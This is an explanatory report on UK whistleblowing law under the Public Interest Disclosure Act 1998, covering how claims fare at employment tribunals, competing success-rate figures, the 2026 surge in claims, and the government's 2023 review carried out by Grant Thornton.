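# UK whistleblowing reform and the proposed Office of the Whistleblower

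## How UK whistleblowing law works and who wants to change it

In British law, whistleblowing means a worker reporting wrongdoing in the public interest. The main statute is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), which came fully into force in July 1999 and added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. PIDA gives workers a legal claim against employers who retaliate, but it did not create a public body to receive whistleblowers' concerns, investigate them, or make sure someone acts on them. For example, a nurse who loses her job after warning of unsafe staffing can take the hospital to an employment tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The tribunal will decide why she lost her job, but it does not have to decide whether the ward was unsafe, and it cannot make the hospital hire more nurses.

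PIDA was meant to do more than compensate workers. According to Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study the government commissioned from the accountancy firm, the Act had to give workers a route for disclosures, protect them and offer redress, and support a change of culture in which employers and others recognise the value of whistleblowing and act on it. Parliament wrote detailed rules for the routes and the redress but none that require an employer to act, and most of the argument about reform starts from that gap.

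The law applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own law because employment rights are devolved there, as the government explains in *Whistleblowing Protections for Sexual Harassment*, a note for businesses. Much of what people call UK whistleblowing reform would therefore apply only to Great Britain.

### From disclosure to claim

A claimant has to satisfy a chain of conditions, and a break anywhere in the chain ends the claim.

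UK whistleblowing law protects only "workers". In employment law, the term ordinarily covers employees and people who contract to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer. For whistleblowing, Parliament extended it to agency workers, some trainees and self-employed NHS practitioners such as doctors and dentists, and a 2015 order added student nurses and midwives. The government's April 2026 *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* also lists police constables and applicants for certain NHS jobs. Protection begins on the first day of employment and continues after the person has left.

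The law still leaves out many people who see wrongdoing at close quarters. According to the same guidance, it is unlikely to protect volunteers, non-executive directors, members of the armed forces, staff of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and most of the self-employed. It also doesn't cover job applicants outside the NHS. The whistleblowing charity Protect intervened in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* to argue that it should, but the Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that Parliament had considered the point in 2015 and the court should not disturb its decision. The Secretary of State could close some of these gaps without a new Act by using an existing power to add categories of people to the definition by order. The ordinary definition may also change. Ministers ask for views on reforming employment status generally in *Make Work Pay* (2026), a separate Department for Business,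 Innovation, Science and Trade consultation that opened on 14 October.

Next comes the content. The worker must disclose information (a bare expression of unhappiness will not do) and must reasonably believe that it tends to show at least one item on a fixed list:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
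- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

A disclosure that meets both this test and the public interest test below is a "qualifying disclosure". The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely to happen, and it can take place in any country. The worker does not have to be right, so long as the belief was reasonable. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it, and a legal adviser cannot claim protection for revealing what a client said in confidence while seeking advice.

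Section 23 of the Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment, the newest item, to the list on 6 April 2026 (Weightmans, 2026). Before then, a worker had to fit a report of harassment under another heading, such as danger to health and safety, according to the government's factsheet on the Act. The amendment mostly removes doubt about whether such reports qualify. It doesn't give employers any new obligation under whistleblowing law to investigate harassment.

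The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this condition in June 2013 and removed PIDA's original requirement that a worker disclose in good faith, so a worker with a grudge against a manager can now qualify. Generally, the wrongdoing must affect people other than the worker. The government's guidance suggests that a tribunal may weigh how many people's interests the disclosure served, how important those interests were and how badly the wrongdoing affected them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer was. No single factor is decisive, so disclosing a large fraud with few victims may well meet the test, and a disclosure doesn't automatically meet it because many people are affected.

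Protection then depends on whom the worker tells, and the conditions get stricter the further the information goes from the workplace. A qualifying disclosure needs to meet no further conditions if the worker makes it to the employer or to another person whose conduct or legal responsibility is in question. Workers may also tell a lawyer while taking legal advice, and staff of some public bodies may tell a minister. A worker can instead go straight to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, whom the Secretary of State has named to receive disclosures on that subject. The worker must then reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's field and that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true. To tell anyone else, such as a journalist or the readers of a social media account, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true,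 must not act for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances. One of four situations must also exist: the worker reasonably expects retaliation for going to the employer or a prescribed person; no prescribed person exists for the matter and the worker reasonably fears that evidence will disappear if the employer hears of it; the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing; or the failure is "exceptionally serious", a phrase the Act does not define.

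When a tribunal considers whether a wider disclosure of this kind was reasonable after an earlier report, it looks at what the employer or regulator did about that report, or might reasonably have done. An employer's inaction therefore strengthens the worker's case for having gone to outsiders, but that is its only legal effect, and the inaction is not itself a breach. Under another small provision from 1998, which may matter more now than it used to, a reward payable under legislation does not count as personal gain, so a worker who hopes for one does not lose protection for that reason.

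A qualifying disclosure to a permitted recipient is a "protected disclosure". Section 47B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives workers a right not to suffer "detriment", any harmful treatment short of dismissal, for making one. Detriment includes cuts in hours and harassment, and can include a deliberate failure to act. Since changes made in 2013, workers can also seek redress for mistreatment by colleagues. An employee's dismissal is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for it, however short the employee's service. If an employer ends the contract of a worker who is not an employee, the worker brings a detriment claim instead.

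Tribunals can award uncapped compensation and, in dismissal cases, order the employer to take the person back. A dismissed employee can apply for "interim relief", an early order that requires the employer to keep paying their salary until the final hearing. Any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer, including a non-disclosure agreement, is void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure.

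These rights are strong on paper, but the trade union law firm Thompsons, responding to an earlier government consultation, objected that they are better described as remedies than as protections, because the whistleblower must first risk a backlash, then live through it, and only then spend time and money seeking a remedy. That seems to describe the mechanism correctly, although the rule against gagging clauses operates in advance and the prospect of an uncapped award presumably deters some employers. Still, PIDA does not make any authority responsible for intervening while retaliation is under way. Interim relief comes closest, but only employees who have already lost their jobs can seek it.

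### What happens to the concern itself

The government tells employers in its guidance that they are "not legally required to act on a whistleblowing disclosure", though acting is good practice. They also do not have to have a whistleblowing policy, keep a disclosure confidential or handle it anonymously at the worker's request. After considering a report, an employer may investigate, refer it to an authority or take no action. Regulators in some sectors have pushed firms to do more. Many organisations still have no internal whistleblowing procedures, but Grant Thornton found literature suggesting that these have become more common generally as employers came to see their use.

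Under PIDA, a worker who reports to a prescribed person, within that person's field, can keep legal protection. The Secretary of State designates prescribed persons by order, and the list includes the Financial Conduct Authority, the Care Quality Commission, HM Revenue and Customs, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and Members of Parliament. Designation does not give a body powers to investigate or a duty to use them. What the body can do with the information depends on the other functions Parliament has given it.

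PIDA does not require prescribed persons to investigate disclosures, and the government's wording reflects this. Many prescribed persons are regulators, which "can investigate and take enforcement action", the business minister Kate Dearden wrote in *Public Sector* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question about oversight of whistleblowing complaints. The government's April 2026 guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, likewise tells them that they "may have" functions on which they can act. Their response can range from a single follow-up call to a large investigation of the organisation. A regulator may still have duties to investigate under its own legislation.

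Most prescribed persons must report each year on the disclosures they receive, a duty Parliament provided for in 2015. They must publish the number of disclosures they received within their field, the number on which they decided to take further action, and a summary of the kinds of action and their effect on the body's work. The government expects the report to show that the body gave every disclosure reasonable consideration. MPs and ministers are among the few prescribed persons who are exempt.

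These reports provide fairly weak accountability. "Further action" includes passing the matter to another body, and a decision to act counts even if the action did not take place during the year. Reports must, for good reason, leave out anything that could identify the whistleblower or the employer, so outsiders cannot use them to trace what happened to a particular warning.

The list of prescribed persons also has gaps. Some of the whistleblowers and literature in Grant Thornton's study pointed to the lack of a specific prescribed person for retail, construction, manufacturing or technology. Workers in those industries may still find a body that covers the subject of their concern, such as health and safety or tax, but they have to work out which one and can lose protection if they choose wrongly. Other whistleblowers were surprised to learn that prescribed persons largely have no remit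 over retaliation. A regulator might take up a safety problem that a worker reported but be unable to help when the employer punishes the worker for reporting it. The worker has to bring that claim to the tribunal themselves.

### Who wants change

Protect, formerly Public Concern at Work, is the longest-established whistleblowing charity. It gives workers free, confidential advice and took part in drafting PIDA. It now campaigns for a broader law, and thinks the current one is weakest where nobody follows up on warnings. In an open letter, Protect (2025) estimated that failing to act on whistleblowers' concerns cost taxpayers at least £426 million across three scandals involving Post Office Horizon, the contractor Carillion and Lucy Letby. This is a campaigner's estimate, and any such figure depends on the assumption that a timely response would have prevented the loss.

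WhistleblowersUK, another campaigning organisation, wants an independent Office of the Whistleblower, as does the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Whistleblowing, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no official powers. Several private member's bills would create such a body. WhistleblowersUK's *Is the UK government leaning into whistleblowing* counts Nicholas Ephgrave, the outgoing head of the Serious Fraud Office, among the idea's supporters. Not all whistleblowers support the Office. Eileen Chubb, a whistleblower and former care assistant who campaigns to replace PIDA altogether, has frequently opposed it.

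The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, until recently the Department for Business and Trade, is responsible for the whistleblowing provisions of the 1996 Act. Its predecessor launched a review in 2023 after calls for reform, particularly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Personnel Today reported that many workers raised concerns about unsafe working practices during that period. In a parliamentary answer in February 2026, Dearden acknowledged that some parliamentarians and others doubted whether the framework was working as well as it should. Two months later, another answer, *Disclosure of Information* (Dearden, 2026), confirmed that the government would consult on the framework.

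The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud, bribery and corruption, wants information about economic crime from whistleblowers and is prepared to pay for it. The law firm Linklaters' *A price on information* records that the SFO's business plan included work on rewards for whistleblowers, and that the government undertook to consider such schemes in its Anti-Corruption Strategy 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) is a consultation that covers both the employment framework and a proposed SFO reward scheme. The SFO has jurisdiction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland, while the whistleblowing provisions of the 1996 Act extend to Scotland but not to Northern Ireland.

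### Main steps, 1998 to December 2026

- 2 July 1998: PIDA receives Royal Assent.
- 2 July 1999: PIDA comes fully into force.
- 25 June 2013: the public interest test takes effect and the good faith requirement goes.
- 2015: Parliament provides for annual reports by prescribed persons.
- March 2023: the government launches its review of the framework.
- July 2025: the government publishes Grant Thornton's research.
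- December 2025: the government commits itself, in the Anti-Corruption Strategy, to exploring reform.
- 6 April 2026: sexual harassment joins the list of wrongdoing.
- 15 April 2026: the government announces that it will consult.
- 12 October 2026: the consultation opens.
- December 2026: the consultation remains open, with a closing date of 8 January 2027.

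## How whistleblowing claims fare at employment tribunals

Workers can enforce the rights PIDA created only at an employment tribunal, and few who start a claim there win a judgment. Campaigners usually put the success rate at 3% or 4%, which is about right as a share of all whistleblowing claims, but most claims settle or otherwise end before a judge rules on them. Among claimants who went through a full hearing in 2020–21, nearly a quarter won.

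### Bringing the claim

Before suing, a worker must normally contact Acas, the public body that tries to settle employment disputes. If the two sides cannot agree, Acas issues a certificate that allows the worker to file a claim. The employer then has 28 days to respond, as Grant Thornton explains, and a judge usually holds a preliminary hearing to decide what is in dispute and when the parties must exchange documents and witness statements.

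A whistleblowing claim can fail because the claimant skipped early conciliation through Acas. Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2025) reports a Court of Appeal ruling on a woman who lost her job, ostensibly through redundancy, and brought whistleblowing claims against several companies and individuals. She also applied for interim relief, which exempts a dismissal claim from early conciliation but not a detriment claim. The court held that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over her detriment claim, but left open the possibility that she could amend.

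Workers have six months to bring a claim over dismissals and other acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The old three-month limit still applies to earlier events. If the employer's acts form a series, the limit runs from the last one. Conciliation pauses the limit. A tribunal can accept a late whistleblowing claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time.

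An internal grievance could easily take longer than the three months whistleblowers had to file a claim. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that having to file before the grievance ended made the dispute adversarial immediately, and that the employer became defensive when it might otherwise have admitted mistakes. A six-month limit should prevent some of this, but whistleblowers will still have to file before the grievance ends if it lasts longer than that.

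Interim relief has a far shorter timetable. The employee must apply within seven days of the dismissal taking effect, often before they have found a lawyer (the government is consulting on extending this to 14 days). A judge holds a quick hearing, generally without witnesses, and decides whether the employee is "likely" to prove at the final hearing that a protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for the dismissal. Since a 1978 case, *Taplin v Shippam*, tribunals have taken "likely" to mean a "pretty good chance" of success, which is a stricter test than "more likely than not", and the employee has to meet it on every element of the claim.

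If an employee wins interim relief and the employer refuses to take them back, the order continues their contract for pay and benefits until the final hearing. The employee keeps that money even if they eventually lose. Because final hearings are now years away, an order can be very expensive, which may be one reason judges are cautious about making them. Howard Kennedy's *Interim relief and whistleblowing* describes the remedy as powerful but rarely granted.

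Applications for interim relief have nonetheless multiplied. Tribunals used to receive about 20 a year in total, and most individual tribunals now receive about that many each month, according to guidance that the Presidents of the Employment Tribunals issued on 22 June 2026 (summarised in Ollivent, 2026, *Employment tribunal claims*). The guidance reinforces the high bar for granting relief (Dino, 2026, *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). An employee with a sound but untidy case therefore has little prospect of an order and must usually manage without a salary until the case ends.

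### Proving the claim

At the final hearing, the worker has to prove on the balance of probabilities that they made a protected disclosure. Workers often rely on several emails and conversations, and the tribunal must test each one separately against every condition in the Act, including those on content and recipient.

Courts have often had to decide whether a worker disclosed information or only made a complaint. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a hospital worker speaking to a manager. Saying that nobody had cleaned the wards for two weeks and that someone had left sharps lying around conveys facts, while saying only that the hospital was not complying with health and safety requirements is an allegation. The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), holding that an allegation can qualify if it contains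 enough specific facts to tend to show the wrongdoing. A vague warning may still not qualify, even if it is well founded.

Many whistleblowing claims seem to fail at tribunals. Matt Wishart, an employment lawyer who acts for employers at Halborns, argues in the firm's *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* that many are grievances about management style or personal treatment "dressed up as whistleblowing". Rose (2026), in *All-staff email from disgruntled employee was not protected disclosure*, reports one such failure. An employee of a claims firm had emailed all staff under the heading "Why I wasn't at the Christmas party", and the tribunal found no protected disclosure. Whistleblowers see the problem differently. One participant in Grant Thornton's focus groups thought that tribunals now expect workers to raise "perfect concerns", in line with the employer's policy, to be protected.

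A worker who clears this stage must still connect the disclosure with what the employer did, and the test depends on the harm.

A detriment claim requires that the disclosure materially (more than trivially) influenced the employer's treatment of the worker, while a whistleblowing dismissal claim requires that it was the only or principal reason for the dismissal. Suppose a manager cuts a nurse's shifts mainly because she is often late, but partly out of irritation at her warning about staffing. She should win a detriment claim. If the manager sacks her with the same motives, her whistleblowing dismissal claim fails, since lateness was the principal reason. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal acknowledged that this difference was anomalous and attributed it to Parliament's decision to place whistleblowing dismissals within the general law of unfair dismissal.

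The burden of proof also differs between detriment and dismissal cases. In a detriment case, once the worker has shown a protected disclosure and harmful treatment, the employer must show why it acted as it did. In a dismissal case, the employer must also prove its reason if the employee has enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. An employee without that service must prove that the disclosure was the reason for the dismissal.

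Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so tribunals usually have to infer it from the evidence. One participant in a focus group of lawyers told Grant Thornton that some employers attribute a dismissal to the claimant's own conduct, or object to the way the claimant raised the concern. That defence can succeed even where the concern was legitimate. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against an auditor whose disclosures were protected, because the bank had dismissed her for how she treated a colleague while raising them. Tribunals can sometimes treat a hidden motive as the reason for dismissal. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's disclosures by building a false case of poor performance, and another manager, who believed it, dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the hidden reason was the reason for dismissal.

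Successful claimants can be compensated for lost pay, pension and benefits, and in detriment claims for injury to feelings too. The tribunal can reduce compensation by up to 25% if the worker did not make the disclosure in good faith. One source in Grant Thornton's literature review gave examples of awards from £100,000 to more than £1 million. Others suggested that awards are low in practice and that some employers do not pay. The Ministry of Justice has suspended its compensation data while it moves to a new case system, so there are no current official averages.

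Even claimants who win have mixed feelings. One told Grant Thornton that they were still worse off than if they had never raised a concern. Another said that their employer kept blocking their promotion after the judgment and that they had no way to go back to the judge who had decided the case.

### The 4% figure and its rivals

The 4% success rate has become associated with the government's 2023 review. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of Grant Thornton's research, includes it among the criticisms set out in that research. But the figure predates the research. Mary Robinson MP, who chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Whistleblowing, wrote in 2022 that "only 4% of people who bring claims succeed", according to ICAEW's *Government to review outdated whistleblowing laws* (2023). In its chapter on tribunals, Grant Thornton instead gives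 3% and 21%, from two pieces of stakeholder literature that it calls inconsistent.

Robinson's sentence, as ICAEW quotes it, has no year or sample attached. It probably goes back to official statistics for 2020–21. The barrister Joseph England broke these down in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023), covering 1,961 whistleblowing claims, both dismissal and detriment:

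| Outcome, 2020–21 | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
| Withdrawn, including private settlements | 28% |
| Dismissed after withdrawal | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing | 2% |
| Default judgment for the claimant | 1% |
| Dismissed under rule 27, an initial sift | 1% |
| Discontinued in some other way | 1% |

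A tribunal can give default judgment when an employer does not respond to a claim. Adding those cases to the wins at a hearing gives 4%, and Robinson's phrase about people who bring claims fits the denominator. The match is an inference from the arithmetic, but no other published figure fits as closely.

The same table also explains the 3% success rate in Protect's *Impact report 2024* (2025). Protect gives this as the rate "for individuals reaching the tribunal stage", which suggests people who get a hearing. In the 2020–21 figures, however, successful claims made up 3% of all claims, including the large majority that never reached a hearing. Claimants won 23% of the claims decided at a full hearing (3 of every 13).

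Researchers who count only cases that got some way through the system find rates in between. The APPG for Whistleblowing's *Making whistleblowing work for society* (2020) presents a University of Greenwich analysis of tribunal judgments in England and Wales, which excludes cases withdrawn before a preliminary hearing. Solicitors Journal's *Blowing the whistle* gives the UK result from an international comparison by the International Bar Association. The International Bar Association's sample was 224 cases in one year, far fewer than the number of claims lodged, so it presumably consists of cases with a published decision.

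Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, studied judgments from 2011 to 2013, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Public Concern at Work reports suggests the odds may be stacked against whistleblowers*. The Law Gazette reported much higher success rates from that study than any later study has found. Part of the difference may be that claimants who lose on whistleblowing can still win on another ground, such as ordinary unfair dismissal.

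Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising* reports that the official data for July to September 2025 recorded no wins.

| Source | Period | Cases counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 2020–21 | 1,961 claims, however they ended | 3% at a hearing; 4% with default judgments |
| England | 2020–21 | Those claims decided at a full hearing | About 23% |
| APPG for Whistleblowing | 2015–2018 | 603 cases that reached at least a preliminary hearing | 12% |
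| Solicitors Journal | 2018 | 224 cases before UK courts | 13.8% |
| Law Gazette | 2011–2013 | Tribunal judgments | 32% without a lawyer; 44% with one |
| Grant Thornton | April 2014 to March 2021 | All whistleblowing claims closed | 38% "in favour of the employee" |
| Empowering People Group | July to September 2025 | 519 cases | None at a full hearing |

Grant Thornton's 38% almost certainly counts settlements through Acas as outcomes in the employee's favour, which would explain why it differs so much from the other figures, since hearing wins, default judgments and Acas settlements together made up 37% of claims in 2020–21. On that measure, whistleblowers did only slightly worse than claimants in general, who got a favourable outcome in 42% of claims.

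The absence of any wins among the 519 cases needs to be interpreted more cautiously than it has been. At the 2020–21 rate, about 16 would have succeeded, and chance alone does not explain the difference. Either claimants' prospects have collapsed or, as seems more likely, the data cover a different set of cases. Breakdowns by type of claim currently include only individual claims on the newer of two case systems, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Claims on a new system are more recent on average. A claim can settle or be withdrawn within months, but one that goes to a full hearing may take years to be recorded as a win or a loss.

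### What a low success rate means

The success rate of whistleblowing claims depends on whether it is calculated from all claims lodged or only those heard. In an invented example, workers lodge 1,000 claims, of which 800 settle, are withdrawn or are struck out. Tribunals hear the other 200, and 40 claimants win. The success rate is 4% of claims lodged and 20% of claims heard.

Now suppose that employers get better at spotting cases they will lose, and settle with 20 of those 40 claimants on terms the claimants are happy to accept. Only 20 of the 180 claims heard now succeed. The success rate falls from 4% to 2% of claims lodged and from 20% to 11% of claims heard, though nobody is worse off. Changes in the success rate are therefore poor evidence of whether the law has become more or less effective.

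Settlements are also hard to classify as wins or losses. A worker may settle because the employer offered what the claim was worth, or because their savings ran out. England points out that employers can seldom recover their legal fees even if they win, so paying off a weak claim may cost less than defeating it. Employers may also want to keep allegations of wrongdoing out of a public judgment. Workers can benefit from secrecy too. One of Grant Thornton's interviewees settled after learning that future employers could search for the case online. The statistics do not record the amounts paid, and many of the withdrawals in the table will be private settlements that nobody reported as such.

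England finds that claimants won 8% of all claims at a hearing in 2020–21 and lost 5%, so they won more than half of the claims that reached a hearing. Whistleblowers won 3% and lost 10%. But disability and race discrimination claimants also won only 3%, and race claimants lost 12%, which gives them a success rate of 20% at full hearings. In all three types of claim, the worker has to establish a motive that the employer denies. The general average includes many simpler disputes, such as those over unpaid wages, where documents may prove the case. Protect itself has said that the 3% must be put into context, as most types of tribunal claim have success rates below 10%.

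Whistleblowing claims do badly in much the same way as discrimination claims, so a flaw peculiar to PIDA cannot be the whole explanation. Strong claims may settle and leave the weaker ones to be heard, people with good cases may fail the legal tests, or many claims may have had poor prospects from the start. All three are probably true to some degree, but nobody has published data that would separate them. The success rate also excludes whistleblowers who suffered retaliation and never sued, and it does not measure whether the original warnings were right.

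It does give a fair idea of the odds for someone who takes a claim to judgment. Those odds are poor, and a worker may reasonably consider them when deciding whether to speak up.

### Costs, representation and health

The cost of bringing a claim varies widely. Tribunals have charged no fees since 2017, and the loser does not usually pay the winner's costs. One whistleblower who appeared without a lawyer told Grant Thornton that the case had involved no direct financial cost. But legal bills can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to Paterson. Legal aid is generally unavailable unless the worker also claims discrimination. Insurance may not cover the bills either. One interviewee's insurer first wanted an assessment of the claim's merits, which was expensive and could not be done properly until the employer's delayed grievance process had finished.

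Most people who ask for help cannot afford those sums. More than half of the callers to Protect's advice line in 2024 earned less than £30,000 a year. Claimants may also be ordered to pay the employer's costs. The Law Gazette reported that in the 2011–2013 judgments, claimants were four times as likely as employers to have to pay the other side's costs.

In the same judgments, claimants with a lawyer won 44% of the time and those without won 32%. Some of this gap may exist because lawyers decline weak cases. Another University of Greenwich report, *Whistleblowing with Discrimination at Employment Tribunal*, found that whistleblowing and discrimination claims are both less likely to succeed when brought together. It attributed much of this to representation, since claimants who combine the two more often act for themselves. It is odd that they do, because legal aid rules favour claims that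 include discrimination. Ministers cannot easily check whether matters have improved, because the Ministry of Justice has suspended its figures on representation too.

Lawyers help partly with practical problems. Claimants who have lost their jobs have often lost access to the documents that would prove their case, and some told Grant Thornton that employers sent crates of papers late at night, repeatedly postponed hearings or offered to settle only when the hearing was close. Regulators give little help. One told the researchers that it turns down requests to attend tribunals and will confirm only that the claimant raised a concern with it.

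The new Fair Work Agency, which enforces some employment rights, might eventually help whistleblowers. Osborne Clarke notes that the Employment Rights Act 2025 lets the agency provide legal assistance and bring tribunal proceedings for a worker. Its announced work is mostly about the minimum wage, holiday pay and sick pay, so help for whistleblowers is not yet certain.

Delays make these problems worse. At the end of June 2026, 70,000 individual claims of all kinds were open, the most in the official series and 51% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice. Tribunals received 14,000 individual claims between April and June and closed 6,100. At that pace, clearing the open claims would take almost three years even if no new ones arrived. Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (2026) reports hearings stretching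 into 2029. Whistleblowing cases are likely to wait longer than most because they tend to need several preliminary hearings and a long final one.

Whistleblowers report serious harm to their health, but the evidence comes from a small group. Grant Thornton interviewed 14 whistleblowers and ran focus groups with others. Campaigning organisations helped to find participants, so people with bad experiences are probably over-represented. Participants described the tribunal process as "soul destroying" and "a public execution". Grant Thornton's literature review found reports of anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts among whistleblowers. A lawyer in one focus group said that all of the numerous claimants they had represented had suffered significant trauma, which the tribunal process often made worse. This evidence does not show how common such harm is, or how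 much of it comes from litigation rather than from losing a job. The APPG's Greenwich study, which had a larger sample, also found that whistleblowers now suffer more and for longer than before. This was its second main finding, after the low success rate.

### The rise in claims in 2026

Whistleblowing claims rose from 157 in 1999 to 1,791 in 2009, according to Personnel Today's *Whistleblower protection law fails to protect workers* (2010). The number was not much higher in 2020–21, but the latest increase is much steeper. Official statistics from June 2026, cited by Ollivent, show that claims rose 134% in a year, from 2,928 to 6,842. She labels the years 2023/24 and 2024/25, but statistics published in June 2026 would normally run to March 2026, so the labels may be a year out. Peninsula's *Employment tribunal cases on the rise* reports a 112% increase from January–March 2025 to the same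 months of 2026.

The true rise in whistleblowing claims is probably well below 134%. In Ollivent's table, unfair dismissal claims rose by 96%, disability discrimination claims by 112%, and every other type listed by at least 70%. But Penningtons' *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* reports that individual claims as a whole rose by only 39% in 2025/26. Nearly every type can have grown about twice as fast as the total only if claimants are putting more types of complaint into each claim or the breakdown has come to cover more of the cases. Both are plausible, because claimants choose the categories by ticking boxes on the claim form and the breakdown includes only cases on the newer case system.

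Still, whistleblowing grew faster than any other category in that table. There were 27 whistleblowing claims for every 100 unfair dismissal claims in the earlier year and 33 in the later one. The change of system does not seem to explain all of the increase.

Artificial intelligence is the explanation lawyers mention most. Chatbots can tell a dismissed employee that a complaint might count as whistleblowing, and then draft the claim. Ollivent reports that the tribunal Presidents' guidance attributes the growing volume of documents and the jump in interim relief applications at least partly to AI tools. According to Halborns, Wishart sees AI-drafted claims that are "often well-written and sound credible", but thinks they are increasing the number of cases but not the number that succeed. The evidence is thin so far, and EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports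 Savings* (2026) reports that judges themselves describe AI's contribution to the complexity of claims as anecdotal.

Other explanations are less discouraging. Ollivent suggests that workers are more aware of their employment rights and more willing to enforce them. The experts Hodge (2026) consulted for *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* disagreed over whether the increase reflects better channels for speaking up, poor corporate governance or quicker complaints through AI. The implications for reform depend on the cause. The case for stronger protection grows if employers are retaliating more, whereas if more workers are pleading whistleblowing in ordinary employment disputes, tribunals need a faster way to sort claims, the lack of which harms genuine whistleblowers, among others.

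The rise began before both the longer time limit, introduced in October 2026, and the unfair dismissal reforms due in January 2027, so neither can have caused it. The reforms may affect future claims, however. At present, employees with less than two years' service generally cannot claim ordinary unfair dismissal, but they can claim whistleblowing dismissal from their first day. Compensation is also uncapped only for the whistleblowing claim. Employees therefore have a reason to plead whistleblowing even when the facts barely support it. From January, the qualifying period for ordinary claims will fall to six months and the compensation cap will end, which will weaken that reason for everyone except those with less than six months' service and those who want interim relief.

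## What the government's 2023 review found

In March 2023 the government began a review of whether whistleblowing law was working. Grant Thornton finished the research within about a year, and ministers published it in July 2025. The research does not show whether the law works. It contains a few useful figures, many accounts from people who have dealt with the law, and a long list of changes that other people have suggested.

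### Why ministers ordered a review

The review began on 27 March 2023, under Rishi Sunak's government. *Government reviews whistleblowing laws*, a UK government press release issued that day, noted that authorities fighting fraud and corruption depend on insiders for evidence. It also noted that the Care Quality Commission and the Health and Safety Executive recorded sharp increases in disclosures at the height of the pandemic. Kevin Hollinrake, then the business minister, said the review had been a priority for him since he joined the government. The UK government's terms of reference, *Review of the whistleblowing framework* (2023), mention ideas for reorganising responsibility for whistleblowing.

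Officials asked how the law had helped people make disclosures and protected workers, whether people could find information about it, what wider effects it had had, and what counts as good practice in responding to a disclosure. They wanted the answers judged against PIDA's three aims: enabling disclosures, protecting workers, and building a culture in which whistleblowing leads to action.

The third aim comes closest to addressing whether anyone deals with the wrongdoing. But Grant Thornton also counted employers and regulators adopting policies that support whistleblowing as "action", and no research question covered how often a warning led anyone to fix the problem. A law could do well on all three aims while much of the wrongdoing continued. The National Law Review's *A Good Start* (2025), a critical analysis of the research, makes much the same objection.

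Grant Thornton also did not examine case law, compare Britain with other countries, or assess the special schemes in the NHS and financial services. It left out people with no workplace relationship to the organisation they report, and the special rules for Crown employment, national security and the police.

### How Grant Thornton gathered its evidence

The main research took place between September and December 2023.

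| Evidence | What it consisted of |
|---|---|
| Literature | 67 items from 2014 to March 2023: 26 from stakeholders such as campaign groups, 14 academic, 12 journalistic and 15 from public bodies, Parliament and international bodies |
| Interviews | 35 people: 14 whistleblowers, 13 representatives of prescribed persons and 8 of employers |
| Focus groups | Two for prescribed persons, two for whistleblowers and their organisations, one for employers and one for lawyers |
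| Official data | Tribunal statistics, and prescribed persons' annual reports for the five years to March 2022 |

The researchers also downloaded 6,784 documents from tribunal cases and tried to use a generative AI model to extract the grounds, outcome and reasons from each. They checked its answers against 25 cases they had read themselves, found too many errors, and abandoned the exercise. It would be worth trying again, because the judgments might show why so many claims fail and AI models have improved a great deal since 2023.

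The way Grant Thornton recruited participants limits the conclusions their evidence can support. The whistleblowers came through campaigning organisations or volunteered, and someone who had reported a problem, seen it fixed and gone back to work had little reason to do either. The employers came from Grant Thornton's own clients and from contacts of the department and the campaigning organisations. Few agreed to take part, and only two people attended the employers' focus group. Firms that treat whistleblowers badly were presumably among the least likely to volunteer. The evidence therefore probably overrepresents whistleblowers who had bad experiences and employers who treat whistleblowers well.

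Grant Thornton chose ten of the 13 prescribed persons it interviewed because they received the most reports, so regulators that receive few are barely represented. The firm also could not recruit enough trade unionists for a focus group.

Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Grant Thornton asked five whistleblowing organisations, including Protect, WhistleblowersUK and Parrhesia, to nominate participants and supply literature. When the same complaint appears in a focus group of whistleblowers and a campaigner's report, the two sources may therefore not be independent. Grant Thornton acknowledged the risk of bias and did not publish counts of how many participants held each view. When it reports the view of a majority of the employers it interviewed, that could mean five people.

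### Who the law covers, and for what

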